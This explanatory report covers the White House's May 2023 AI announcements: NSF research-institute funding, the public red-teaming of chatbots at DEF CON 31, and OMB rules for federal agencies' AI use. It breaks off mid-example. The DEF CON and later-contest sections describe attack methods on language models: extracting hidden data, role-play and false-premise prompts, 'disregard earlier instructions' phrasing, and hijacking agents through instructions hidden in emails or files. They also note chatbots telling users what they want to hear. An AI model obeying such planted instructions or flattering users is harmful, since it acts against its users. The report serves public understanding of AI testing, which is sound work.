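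Some people in the technology industry doubted that stricter rules would work. Craig Burland of the cybersecurity company Inversion6 told VOA that developers could build models anywhere in the world and that any regulation would be "largely ceremonial and practically unenforceable". His objection is fair for small models that anyone can copy, but it was weaker for the most capable systems of 2023. A government can find a company that spends $100 million on a model, and according to Fist, the companies at the meeting had produced most of the largest models of the previous two years.

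The administration said it was open to binding rules but that Congress needed to act, partly because a president could not create a general licensing system for AI without Congress. But the official on the background call asked Congress only to hold technology companies accountable, "including for algorithmic discrimination", and in April Biden had asked for a privacy law. Neither request included a review of AI systems before their release. Privacy was a real gap, and the Congressional Research Service also pointed legislators to it in a primer on generative AI published on May 23, MeriTalk reported.

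The requests to the companies were very general, but officials did not need a law to make them more specific. They could have asked each chief executive to name the tests his company would run on its next model, or to publish a summary of its training data. They may have done so in parts of the conversation that the White House did not publish. In July the companies made more detailed voluntary commitments without any new law.

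Laurie Harris found that members of Congress introduced at least 40 bills dealing at least partly with AI between the start of 2023 and June, and that none had been enacted by then. Two years later, no federal law yet gave any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a voluntary procedure for companies to submit models to the government before release. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) had described the procedure shortly beforehand. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published the text by September 10. Later that month six companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", but *White House,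 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that he announced no means of enforcing them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it by December 2026. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

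## The $140 million for AI research institutes

Only one of the three announcements on the morning of May 4 included funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main civilian funder of basic AI research, would put $140 million into seven new National AI Research Institutes. The White House official on the background call said this would bring the total to 25 institutes and half a billion dollars.

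### What an institute is

A National AI Research Institute is usually a network of researchers at several universities. NSF makes a large grant to a lead university, which passes part of it on to the others. NSF launched the programme with other federal agencies in October 2019. The programme funded seven institutes in 2020, and NSF added 11 more in 2021.

In its call for proposals for the next round, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), NSF asked for larger and longer-running research than a typical grant supports. Each institute had to do "foundational" research, on methods that would work in any field, and "use-inspired" research, in which researchers look for new methods by working on a practical problem such as which crops to plant. Institutes also had to train students and keep bringing in outside partners.

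NSF sets the themes and selects the winning proposals, and other agencies share the cost of the themes that interest them. Companies can also contribute, as IBM did for the cybersecurity theme in this round. IBM could not take part in the expert review of proposals or join any proposal under that theme, but it was to get a free licence to use the resulting inventions in its products. None of the four companies at the White House meeting helped pay for the seven institutes. However, Google had co-funded an earlier institute on care for older people, and it collaborates with the new cybersecurity institute, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2023).

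### The seven institutes

NSF named the seven in its own announcement on May 4:

| Institute | Lead university | Subject | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) | University of Maryland | What makes AI trustworthy, and how to design and govern it | NSF, NIST |
| Agent-based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation (ACTION) | University of California, Santa Barbara | AI agents that help people defend computer networks | NSF, Department of Homeland Security, IBM |
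| Climate-Land Interactions, Mitigation, Adaptation, Tradeoffs and Economy (AI-CLIMATE) | University of Minnesota Twin Cities | Measuring and reducing the climate effects of farms and forests | Department of Agriculture |
| Artificial and Natural Intelligence (ARNI) | Columbia University | Links between AI and the science of the brain | NSF, Department of Defense |
| Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM) | Carnegie Mellon University | Decisions in disasters and public health | NSF |
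| Inclusive Intelligent Technologies for Education (INVITE) | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Classroom tools that build persistence, resilience and collaboration | NSF, Department of Education |
| Exceptional Education (AI4ExceptionalEd) | University at Buffalo | Screening children for speech and language needs | NSF, Department of Education |

NSF planned to start the Buffalo institute in January 2023 and the other six on June 1. It described the funding as covering an initial five years. The TRAILS grant, for example, runs from June 2023 to May 2028, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award data.

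The White House fact sheet described the $140 million as NSF funding, but the Department of Agriculture paid for all of AI-CLIMATE, and partners covered part of the cost of five other institutes. The University of Minnesota's *AI Climate Institute* puts AI-CLIMATE's cost at $20 million.

### How much money it was

Each of the seven institutes gets about $20 million over five years, an average of $4 million a year, which comes to $28 million a year for all seven. Neither the White House fact sheet nor NSF's announcement mentioned the five-year period, so a reader could easily have mistaken the $140 million for one year's funding.

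NSF also commits the money in stages. It initially committed $2.25 million to TRAILS, and the total had reached $17.2 million by September 2025. It had committed $11.9 million to ARNI by August 2025 and $8.3 million to ACTION, according to HigherGov. The smaller totals are not evidence of cuts, because more instalments may follow.

Each institute then divides its share. ACTION has eleven universities, including Santa Barbara, so an equal split would give each about $360,000 a year.

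The companies at the meeting were working on a much larger scale. Alphabet's annual report for 2023 shows about $45 billion of spending on research and development, or more than $120 million a day. The five-year budget for all seven institutes was worth little more than one day of that. Alphabet's figure includes much research that has nothing to do with chatbots, but Tim Fist's estimate of the cost of building just one new leading system, $100 million, is still more than three times what the seven institutes together would receive in a year.

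University researchers could still do useful work on that budget, since many questions about AI do not require building a new frontier model. But they could not expect to build one themselves, so they would depend on companies for access to the most capable systems. The administration had a separate plan, the National AI Research Resource, to give researchers more computing power and data. When Mohar Chatterjee, a reporter on the background call, asked how the institutes' findings would help federal agencies carry out the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the official talked about the research resource instead.

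The seven institutes were also a small part of NSF's own work on AI. In 2026 the agency said it invested a total of more than $700 million a year in the field, about 25 times the institutes' combined average annual budget.

### How much of it dealt with the risks

Only a minority of the money went to institutes studying the risks that officials raised with the chief executives. TRAILS, the one institute devoted to whether people can trust AI systems, accounts for a seventh of the total. Including ACTION, because the official listed hacking among the risks, brings the share to two-sevenths, or $40 million.

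The other five mostly apply AI to other problems or, in ARNI's case, study intelligence itself. Some also address risk. Applicants for the two education institutes had to address algorithmic bias, transparency and data privacy in their plans, and AI-SDM aims for officials to be able to trust the decisions they make with AI. A strict count by subject therefore somewhat understates the share. But some of the research could also make AI more powerful. Bindu Nair, who ran the Defense Department's basic research office, hoped that ARNI would lead to "more capable and trustworthy AI".

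None of the seven institutes focused mainly on testing leading companies' models or on the danger of people losing control of AI. NSF's call did touch on loss of control in its trustworthy AI theme, where NSF wrote that as researchers pursued general AI, the requirements for trusting a system would begin to resemble those for trusting another person.

#### TRAILS

The University of Maryland runs TRAILS with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its researchers think that the people an AI system affects should have a say in its design, particularly groups that developers have tended to leave out. Some work with communities on design, and others write algorithms that make AI systems more robust or easier to understand. The institute also develops ways to measure how people perceive a system's explanations and studies the rules that govern data and technology.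 Ethnographers observe the institute to see how technical choices affect governance.

The work on measurement comes closest to what officials discussed at the White House. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, said in NSF's announcement that the ability to measure AI's trustworthiness was still "limited". NSF expected the winning team to work with NIST on benchmarks, testing facilities and certification methods. Without such methods, it would be hard to check AI systems as officials wanted.

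TRAILS has publicised a University of Maryland study's finding that AI hiring tools may favour text they generated themselves. If they do, an applicant who writes an application unaided could lose out to one who lets a chatbot write it. Bias in hiring was one of the official's examples on the eve of the meeting.

Much of the institute's other recent news is about projects that are just starting. TRAILS (2025) announced seven small grants that July, and in a later round it gave five teams a total of just over $515,000. One of those teams will use a database of AI incidents to study why people react differently to the same failure. Another will study how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., apply general AI principles in their everyday work. The grants are meant to produce preliminary results that the teams can use to apply for funding elsewhere, so they don't yet show what the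 institute has found.

#### ACTION

ACTION uses AI to protect computer networks. Its researchers want to build software agents that find weaknesses, detect attacks, work out who is responsible and respond. The agents would work with human security staff and keep learning from them. NSF reasoned in 2021 that attackers and defenders would both increasingly use AI, and that human teams could not keep up with large, coordinated attacks.

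This differs from the problem in the White House readout, which was how to protect AI systems from attackers. NSF told applicants that it was unlikely to consider proposals mainly about adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool or corrupt AI models. It did suggest research on attacks against the institute's own agents, such as feeding them false data. AI companies might learn something from that research, but ACTION was not set up to prevent the theft of their models.

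Concrete results are harder to identify for ACTION than for TRAILS. In June 2026, the introduction on the ACTION Institute's website still used the future tense to describe what its agents would do. That is weak evidence of slow progress, because research groups often leave such introductions unchanged for years.

### Whether the money was new

The White House listed the institutes under "new investments", and the official on the call spoke of "an additional $140 million". MeriTalk, a trade publication, called the money "fresh funding".

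NSF had planned the spending long before the meeting. It published its call for proposals on October 8, 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The call already listed seven awards, a total of $140 million and the themes. In it, NSF also said it expected to announce most of the winners in April 2023, so the May 4 announcement came only a few days later than planned.

Applicants had to submit full proposals by May 13, 2022. NSF scheduled interviews with most of the finalists between November 28 and December 22, starting the week ChatGPT was released. Hal Daumé, the director of TRAILS, said in BestColleges' *Three Universities, National Science Foundation Take on AI’s Trustworthiness* that his team had about four hours in their interview to convince the panel to give them $20 million, and that everything he said felt "super-consequential".

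NSF had already announced one of the seven institutes, the one in Buffalo, and its $20 million in January 2023. The agency acknowledged this in its May announcement, but the White House fact sheet included the institute among those "announced today". NSF therefore announced six new institutes and about $120 million on May 4.

The institutes would almost certainly have gone ahead without the meeting, and they did not increase NSF's planned spending. In the White House's defence, the awards were new, NSF had warned in 2021 that they depended on available funding, and the fact sheet did not present them as a response to ChatGPT.

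### The institutes since 2023

All seven appear to have survived the change of administration in January 2025. AIVO, the hub that connects the institutes, counted 25 of them after the 2023 round, 27 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. Each increase matched the number of new institutes, which suggests that none of the original 25 had closed. The Buffalo institute opened a 3,000-square-foot headquarters on campus in April 2024, according to the University at Buffalo. Both it and ACTION were still listed in AIVO's directory, *AI Institutes*, in March 2026.

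In 2023 NSF said that TRAILS would support "communities whose voices have been marginalized". By July 2025 TRAILS was describing its mission as encouraging "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. The new wording suited the Trump administration, which told NIST that month to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI guidance. The official grant description still referred to marginalised groups in September.

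The Minnesota institute dropped "climate" from its name and became AI-LEAF, short for Land, Economy, Agriculture & Forestry. The University of Minnesota's *AI-LEAF Institute* was already using the new name in July 2024, six months before Trump took office, so his administration did not cause this change.

The wider programme kept growing for a time. The two institutes added in 2024 work on astronomy, and the Simons Foundation, a private charity, agreed to pay half their cost. In 2025 NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced another $100 million for five institutes and AIVO. Three of the five dated from 2020 and were getting a second grant, which suggests that the seven institutes of 2023 may also be renewed when their first grants end in about 2028.

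NSF presented the 2025 awards as a way to "secure American leadership in AI", whereas in 2023 it had emphasized ethics and trust more. The subject matter changed less than the tone. One of the two new institutes, led by Brown University, is trying to make AI assistants safer, which is closer to the concerns of the May 4 meeting than most of the 2023 institutes' work was.

In November 2026 NSF's funding page for the programme still described only the 2024 and 2025 awards and listed no newer competition. NSF continued to list the institutes among its main AI investments on its *Super Intelligence* page, which it had renamed because an executive order of September 29 required the term. Some of its new money was going to infrastructure. In the summer of 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs to give researchers more of the computing power and data that universities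 had lacked in 2023.

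## The public test of AI models at DEF CON

In its second announcement of May 4, the White House named seven AI developers that had agreed to let the public test their systems in August at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The seven were the four companies at the meeting plus Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI. The test would take place in the AI Village, the convention's AI section, and would run on software from Scale AI, which already worked for most of the developers.

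The administration promised in its fact sheet that thousands of people would evaluate the models "thoroughly" and explore how they aligned with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework. Researchers and the public would learn about the models' effects, and the companies could fix the problems people found.

### Red-teaming, from the military to chatbots

The method was red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The American military began the practice in Cold War simulations in the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). A red team attacked as the enemy, while a blue team defended and fixed weaknesses in the defences. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea. An organisation hires people to break into its systems and report how they did it, so that it can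 fix the weaknesses before criminals find them.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events to study how red-teaming changed when it was applied to AI. A traditional red team examines an organisation's staff and procedures as well as its technology. AI developers mostly use the term more narrowly, to mean typing messages into a finished model to see whether it will produce something it shouldn't. Some people with experience of traditional red-teaming object to this use of the term. One told Singh and colleagues that his job had been to tell organisations they needed a risk assessment, rather than to attack models.

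Language models, the systems that produce the text in ChatGPT and similar chatbots, are also an unusual target. Anyone who can write a sentence can attack one, without the technical skill needed to attack a computer network. The developer's instructions and the user's words reach the model in the same form, so a user can write something that the model treats as an instruction. Success is also harder to define than in a network break-in, because people can disagree about whether a paragraph is biased or misleading.

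AI developers had already been red-teaming their own systems. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, OpenAI used outside experts to look for risks in its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, and Anthropic reported in August 2022 on attacks on its models by paid crowdworkers. The developers chose the testers in all these cases, whereas anyone who queued long enough at DEF CON could take part.

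### How the White House became involved

Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded the AI Village, had been planning something similar since before the release of ChatGPT. At DEF CON in 2022 he set up image generators for visitors to play with, and showed them the models' biases by displaying 1,000 generated pictures of surgeons and 1,000 of nurses. He writes in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that a few developers were interested in a larger event until ChatGPT came out and users began publicising chatbots' failures in large numbers. The developers' lawyers and communications staff then saw the AI Village as another source of the same trouble. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

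Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan. He arranged a trial in March at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, where students attacked an openly available model. Cattell met policy people there, including a member of OSTP's staff, and the office liked the event because it fitted the Blueprint. Rumman Chowdhury, the leader of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and former head of an AI ethics team at Twitter, agreed to direct the design of the challenges.

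At the end of March the organisers still had no firm agreement from any model developer. Firm agreements followed within weeks, once the White House wanted to announce the event and the companies' most senior people had to approve it. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* also credits the White House with persuading the companies. The administration therefore made far more difference to this event than to the research institutes, which NSF had been planning since 2021.

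The negotiations also produced two restrictions. Participants would not know whose model they were testing, and the organisers would wait six months after the convention before disclosing flaws. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell told CyberScoop.

The final list of companies differed slightly from the one in the fact sheet. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' statement on Business Wire, names eight developers that supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta joined after the announcement, so Meta took part although the White House had left it out of the meeting. Microsoft was on the original list, but the organisers mention only its "participation", and Cattell wrote that they included it for its excellent red team. CyberScoop counts Microsoft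 among the companies whose models people tested, which conflicts with the organisers' total of eight.

### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Google provided 156 laptops, and each participant had 50 minutes at one. The screen showed 21 challenges in random order, and participants could choose which to attempt. Each challenge was to make a model fail in a particular way, such as by giving a wrong calculation, describing a nonexistent law or disclosing a hidden credit card number. The organisers had dropped image generators from the plan because disturbing pictures affect people more than disturbing text. They kept a therapist on call, but nobody asked for one.

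Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and independent judges awarded points if it was good enough. The three top scorers each won an Nvidia graphics processor worth about $4,500. Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, came first, with 21 of his 24 submissions accepted.

Grading was a weak point. In a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell found some submissions that he could not judge because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that final grades needed more than one person. But experts could still disagree, as they did in a case that CyberScoop reported. One challenge was to make a model assert that some people were less valuable than others, and a participant got one to rate doctors above other professions. Chowdhury considered this a failure because who gets to become a doctor is not random, while other judges thought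 the model had only described the profession's value to society.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. The organisers had expected more than 3,000, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. About 2,500 people lined up on the first day alone, so the shortfall does not suggest a lack of interest. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in the center's *Summer of AI Action* that many waited over an hour and that the overloaded systems crashed periodically. Cattell blamed the convention's congested network and how Scale's platform handled it.

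The White House had promised that "community partners" would join the experts, but did not explain the term when a reporter asked about it on the background call. The partners included 220 community college students and others from 18 states. The group Black Tech Street also brought more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historic Black district of Tulsa. Arati Prabhakar spent an hour trying the challenges and talking to students.

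### What the participants found

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the totals. Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models, submitted 6,384 of them as successes and had 2,702 accepted. The success rate was therefore about 15% of all conversations or 42% of submissions. (The slides put the second figure at 45.39%, which does not match their own totals.)

Neither rate measures how often a chatbot would fail in normal use. Nearly everyone in the room was trying to cause a failure, which raises the rates, but a failure counted only if the participant noticed and submitted it, which lowers them.

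The rates for individual challenges are more informative. The table combines conversation counts from the slides with acceptance rates that ITPro Today took from the organisers' full report.

| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
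| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
| Assert that some group of people is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The models also protected confidential information poorly. Judges accepted more than half of the submissions in the challenges to extract a hidden credit card number and to gain administrator rights at a fictitious company.

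In general, participants found it easy to make a chatbot produce false statements and harder to make it produce hateful ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because developers had trained many models to refuse offensive requests, but a model cannot avoid errors in the same way when it has no reliable means of detecting them.

Well-known tricks worked poorly. Telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts, and giving it a role to play at the start succeeded in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Participants did better when they asked for fiction, spoke with authority on a subject or built a false assumption into a question. Some of the best submissions Cattell saw consisted of a single exchange.

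These methods are hard to tell apart from ordinary use, which the organisers considered one of their main findings. People tell chatbots about their opinions and circumstances to get better answers, which can lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. Companies can block known tricks but can't reasonably block stories or mistaken questions. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions.

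Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, found this kind of everyday failure when he asked a model about William H. Murray, an important politician in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist segregation laws. Moreno worried about students who would turn to chatbots for history that their schools avoided. Another participant, Andreas Haupt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told CyberScoop that the models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English.

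The organisers wrote that the models did not push users towards more extreme views, unlike social media algorithms, which they believed had done so. The models usually matched the harmfulness of what the user had written, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation. The organisers acknowledged that matching can still reinforce a user's views.

### Did the test show whether the models followed the Blueprint?

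The organisers linked every challenge to at least one principle of the Blueprint. Of the 21 challenges, 14 concerned safe and effective systems, 11 algorithmic discrimination, four data privacy, and four notice and explanation, with some counted more than once. The organisers linked none to the fifth principle, that people should be able to turn to a human instead of an automated system, although their press statement said the challenges reinforced all five. The omission is understandable, because testers can't learn from a conversation with a chatbot whether the organisation using it also offers a human alternative.

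A larger difficulty is that the Blueprint sets no pass mark. Judges accepted 24% of submissions in a challenge about bias, but that figure does not establish whether a model offers enough protection against discrimination. It also covers eight very different systems. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Because the data did not identify the vendors, readers could learn about the flaws of chatbots as a group but could not compare OpenAI's with Google's.

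The exercise had even less to do with compliance with the NIST framework, which mostly covers how an organisation manages risk. Attacks on a finished model can help with the framework's "measure" activity, but they cannot show who in the company is responsible for a risk or what the company does once it knows about one.

The organisers claimed only that they had "operationalised" the Blueprint, meaning that they had turned its principles into tasks people could carry out. That claim is fair, and it matches what Bill Drexel of CNAS had hoped for in May, when he wrote that the exercise might make both documents more practical without giving them more authority. The White House had also been cautious, using the word "explore" in its fact sheet. Some readers may still have expected hackers to measure each model against official standards, which the exercise did not do.

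Specialists have since drawn the same distinction. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), written by members of Microsoft's red team, includes the lesson "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". The AI Village itself conceded in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single examples of bad behaviour can show testers where to look but do not amount to a proper evaluation.

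### Was it thorough and independent?

On the background call before the meeting, the reporter Justin Sink asked whether testing would continue as companies released new products or whether this was "a one-shot snapshot". The official called it "an important first step" and said more details would follow, but she did not promise further tests.

Heather Frase, a senior fellow at CSET, told the AP on the day of the announcement that the event could be a novel way to test for risks, though probably not as thorough as a prolonged audit. She expected skilled and creative people to do the work "in one kind of big burst". An auditor could spend months on one model, repeat the same test many times and ask the developer for records.

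The numbers support her point. Participants chose their own challenges, and 2,350 conversations were about the credit card number but only 191 about overcorrection, a politically sensitive subject. An even split of those 191 across the eight models would give each about 24. No challenge dealt specifically with biological weapons, although the White House had listed biosecurity among its concerns in the same fact sheet.

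The timing also limited the test. The fact sheet promised assessments of "existing" systems, whereas Tim Fist of CNAS thought evaluations should ideally come before release. Singh and colleagues criticize public red-teaming more broadly because it lets people judge systems companies have already built but gives them no say in what companies build. They still value such events as public education, and Ji also saw them as a way to teach people about the risks of language models.

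A crowd could find problems in the models that the companies could not easily find alone. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that his company had a large evaluation team but could not "red team at scale" internally. Participants could also attack the models without breaking the companies' terms of service, so the event was safer for them than experimenting at home.

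The White House had described the exercise as independent of both the government and the companies. It was independent in that participants chose their own methods and a separate panel did the judging. But Chowdhury said her organisation had designed the challenges "in equal partnership" with the model companies, the White House and civil society groups. Five people, including some from Cohere and Google, wrote the final report. They said they had done the analysis independently, but all the partners received the report for review before publication. An outside auditor would normally keep more distance from the companies it examines.

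### Fixes and publication

Michigan Public (2023) reported that the companies would use the contest data to make their systems safer. It is hard to tell whether they did, because the organisers' summary lists no repairs. The data also omitted company names, so an outsider could not match a failure in August to a later change in a particular product.

Many of the failures also couldn't be patched like ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often close a security hole with a few lines of code, but to stop a model from making arithmetic mistakes or accepting false assumptions, a developer has to retrain it or add other safeguards, which the developer may be doing anyway for its next release. The White House had said only that the test would "enable" companies to take steps, so strictly speaking it kept its promise by getting them the information.

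The organisers released basic statistics later in August 2023 and planned to publish their main report in February 2024, but it did not appear until April 3, almost eight months after the convention. Companies were replacing their models every few months, so the findings were already partly out of date.

The organisers had scheduled the full public dataset for August 2024, but Singh and colleagues cite a version that was online by June. Humane Intelligence later used the data in a programme that paid people to find bias in AI systems. The organisers suggested that developers could use the conversations to check how often new models refused requests or produced abusive text. If developers did so, the exercise had some lasting value as a test that anyone could repeat.

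### Public testing since 2023

Red-teaming soon became part of federal policy. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes that the order mentioned red-teaming eight times. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

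The AI Village held a second, very different exercise at DEF CON in August 2024. Its 495 participants all tested one system, the Open Language Model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They had to show and write up a flaw in the model's general behaviour rather than produce a single bad answer. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how the developer's representatives then accepted or rejected each report, paid for good ones and decided on changes to the model's documentation. Outside experts were available to help with disputes. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called this version "less flashy and more procedural" than the one the White House had backed.

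The second exercise addressed some criticisms of the first, because participants knew what they were testing and the public could see how the developer responded to the findings. But it covered only one open model and none of the products that the four chief executives had discussed with Harris, so it did not update the 2023 results. When the AI Village announced a third edition for August 2025, it said that "AI red teaming is broken" because small teams were finding flaws too slowly, and again proposed using large crowds.

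Other organisers have run much bigger contests. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models working as agents, which could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The American government's AI Safety Institute helped with the judging, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. The models were anonymous during the contest, as they had been at DEF CON.

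The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it within NIST. CAISI later worked with Gray Swan, the British institute and several leading developers on data from another public contest, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents. An attacker does this by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read, so that the agent acts against its user. Participants made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against all 13 models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

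Unlike the DEF CON organisers, CAISI could compare the models. Some were much easier to hijack than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Findings like these can help a business choose which agent to trust with its email, which the pooled 2023 results could not do.

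Singapore's government has continued the DEF CON exercise's work on social harms. In 2024 it organised a challenge with Humane Intelligence in which people from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. The 2026 challenge drew more than 80 participants from 14 countries and focused on whether AI applications leak private data. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), a summary by IMDA, the government agency in charge, reports that simple techniques could still extract such data and that the applications could behave differently between languages.

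The Trump administration's voluntary procedure of August 2026 provides for government testing before release, the stage Fist recommended in 2023. Its text was still unpublished in early September, so outsiders knew less about its rules than DEF CON visitors had known about the rules of the public test.

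## The promised rules for federal agencies' use of AI

The White House's remaining announcement on May 4 was that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would publish draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI "this summer" and finalise them after hearing from the public. In its fact sheet, the White House promised that the rules would centre on people's rights and safety whenever agencies developed, bought or used AI. It also wanted the rules to serve as a model for state and local governments and for businesses.

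Reporters on the background call learned little more. Natalie Alms asked whether agencies would have to evaluate the AI they already used, much as companies were letting the public test theirs. According to the White House transcript, the official replied that the draft would give a fuller answer. The official told another reporter that the equity order Biden had signed in February was the foundation of the work.

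### Whom OMB guidance binds

OMB prepares the president's budget and oversees the management of federal agencies. It regularly sends them memoranda that they have to follow, on subjects such as technology and purchasing. OMB "guidance" is therefore stronger than the Blueprint or the NIST framework, which agencies could ignore.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments". A president's order is usually too broad for an agency to apply to a particular computer program. OMB's instructions must be more specific but still suit both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that assesses veterans' suicide risk. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the first memorandum, so she is not a neutral judge of the memoranda's importance.

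Congress had already ordered the guidance twice, first in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and then, when OMB had still issued nothing by 2022, in the Advancing American AI Act. The fact sheet mentioned neither law. The May 4 promise added a date and a focus on rights and safety to what Congress had already required. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that OMB issue guidance "in accordance with federal law".

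The rules did not bind companies, which could release a new chatbot to the public without meeting any of the requirements. When Brittany Trang asked on the background call whether the rules would affect how agencies regulated AI, the official did not want to answer before the guidance was released. OMB's final version did not cover how agencies regulate other people's AI.

The rules could still affect companies that sold AI to the government. OMB covered purchasing in a separate memorandum in September 2024, which it replaced in April 2025. The newer version requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor a system's performance and risks, and to comply with the safeguards for the most consequential uses, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A supplier that dislikes these terms can decline the contract and still sell to other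 customers.

### The draft and the public's comments

OMB published the draft rules on November 1, 2023, about six weeks after the end of summer. Harris announced them during a visit to Britain for a summit on AI safety. Two days earlier, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which also told OMB to write the rules. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB must have started before the order was signed, since the draft was 26 pages long.

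The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* lists the draft's main requirements, including assessing the effects of AI systems, training the people who operated them and letting the public appeal harms. The administration also planned to build on the draft in a pledge with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries.

The public had from November 2 to December 5 to comment. OMB received 208 written submissions and turned down a few requests for more time. It explained its decisions in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

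Some commenters feared that agency officials would have too much freedom to waive the safeguards, and suggested time limits on waivers or a ban on them. OMB kept the waivers but required each agency to confirm every year that its waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each one with its justification. OMB also moved the lists of sensitive uses to an appendix, where it could update them more easily.

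OMB rejected a proposal to make agencies' funding depend on compliance, replying that it had several ways to oversee agencies and did not think it necessary or appropriate to commit to particular penalties in advance. This left the strength of enforcement to whoever was running OMB. The final memorandum also "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so anyone treated unfairly by an agency's software would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to due process.

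### What the final memorandum required

Shalanda Young, the director of OMB, signed the final version on March 28, 2024, almost eleven months after the White House announced it. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, applied to independent regulators such as the FTC, whereas the February 2023 equity order had only encouraged them to comply.

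Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, who would promote the technology and manage its risks. Large agencies also had to set up a board of senior officials. Within 180 days, each agency had to publish a plan for complying.

Agencies had to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. From 2024 they also had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department had to publish only overall figures, and intelligence agencies did not have to publish an inventory.

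The strictest rules applied to AI that served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them. Intelligence agencies were again exempt, as was any AI in a national security system.

Agencies had three other ways to avoid the deadline or a requirement:

- OMB could grant an extension of up to a year for a particular use.
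- The chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.
- The chief AI officer could decide that a system on OMB's list of sensitive uses did not in fact meet the definition.

The officer could not delegate the last two decisions, had to base them on a written assessment of the particular system, and had to report them to OMB within 30 days.

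### An example: software that flags benefit fraud

Suppose that a benefits agency wants to buy software that scores claims for signs of fraud, and plans to stop payments on claims with high scores. Under M-24-10 it would go through these steps:

1. The agency checks OMB's list, which includes detecting fraud against government services among the uses that presumably affect rights. Unless the chief AI officer makes an exception, the minimum practices apply.
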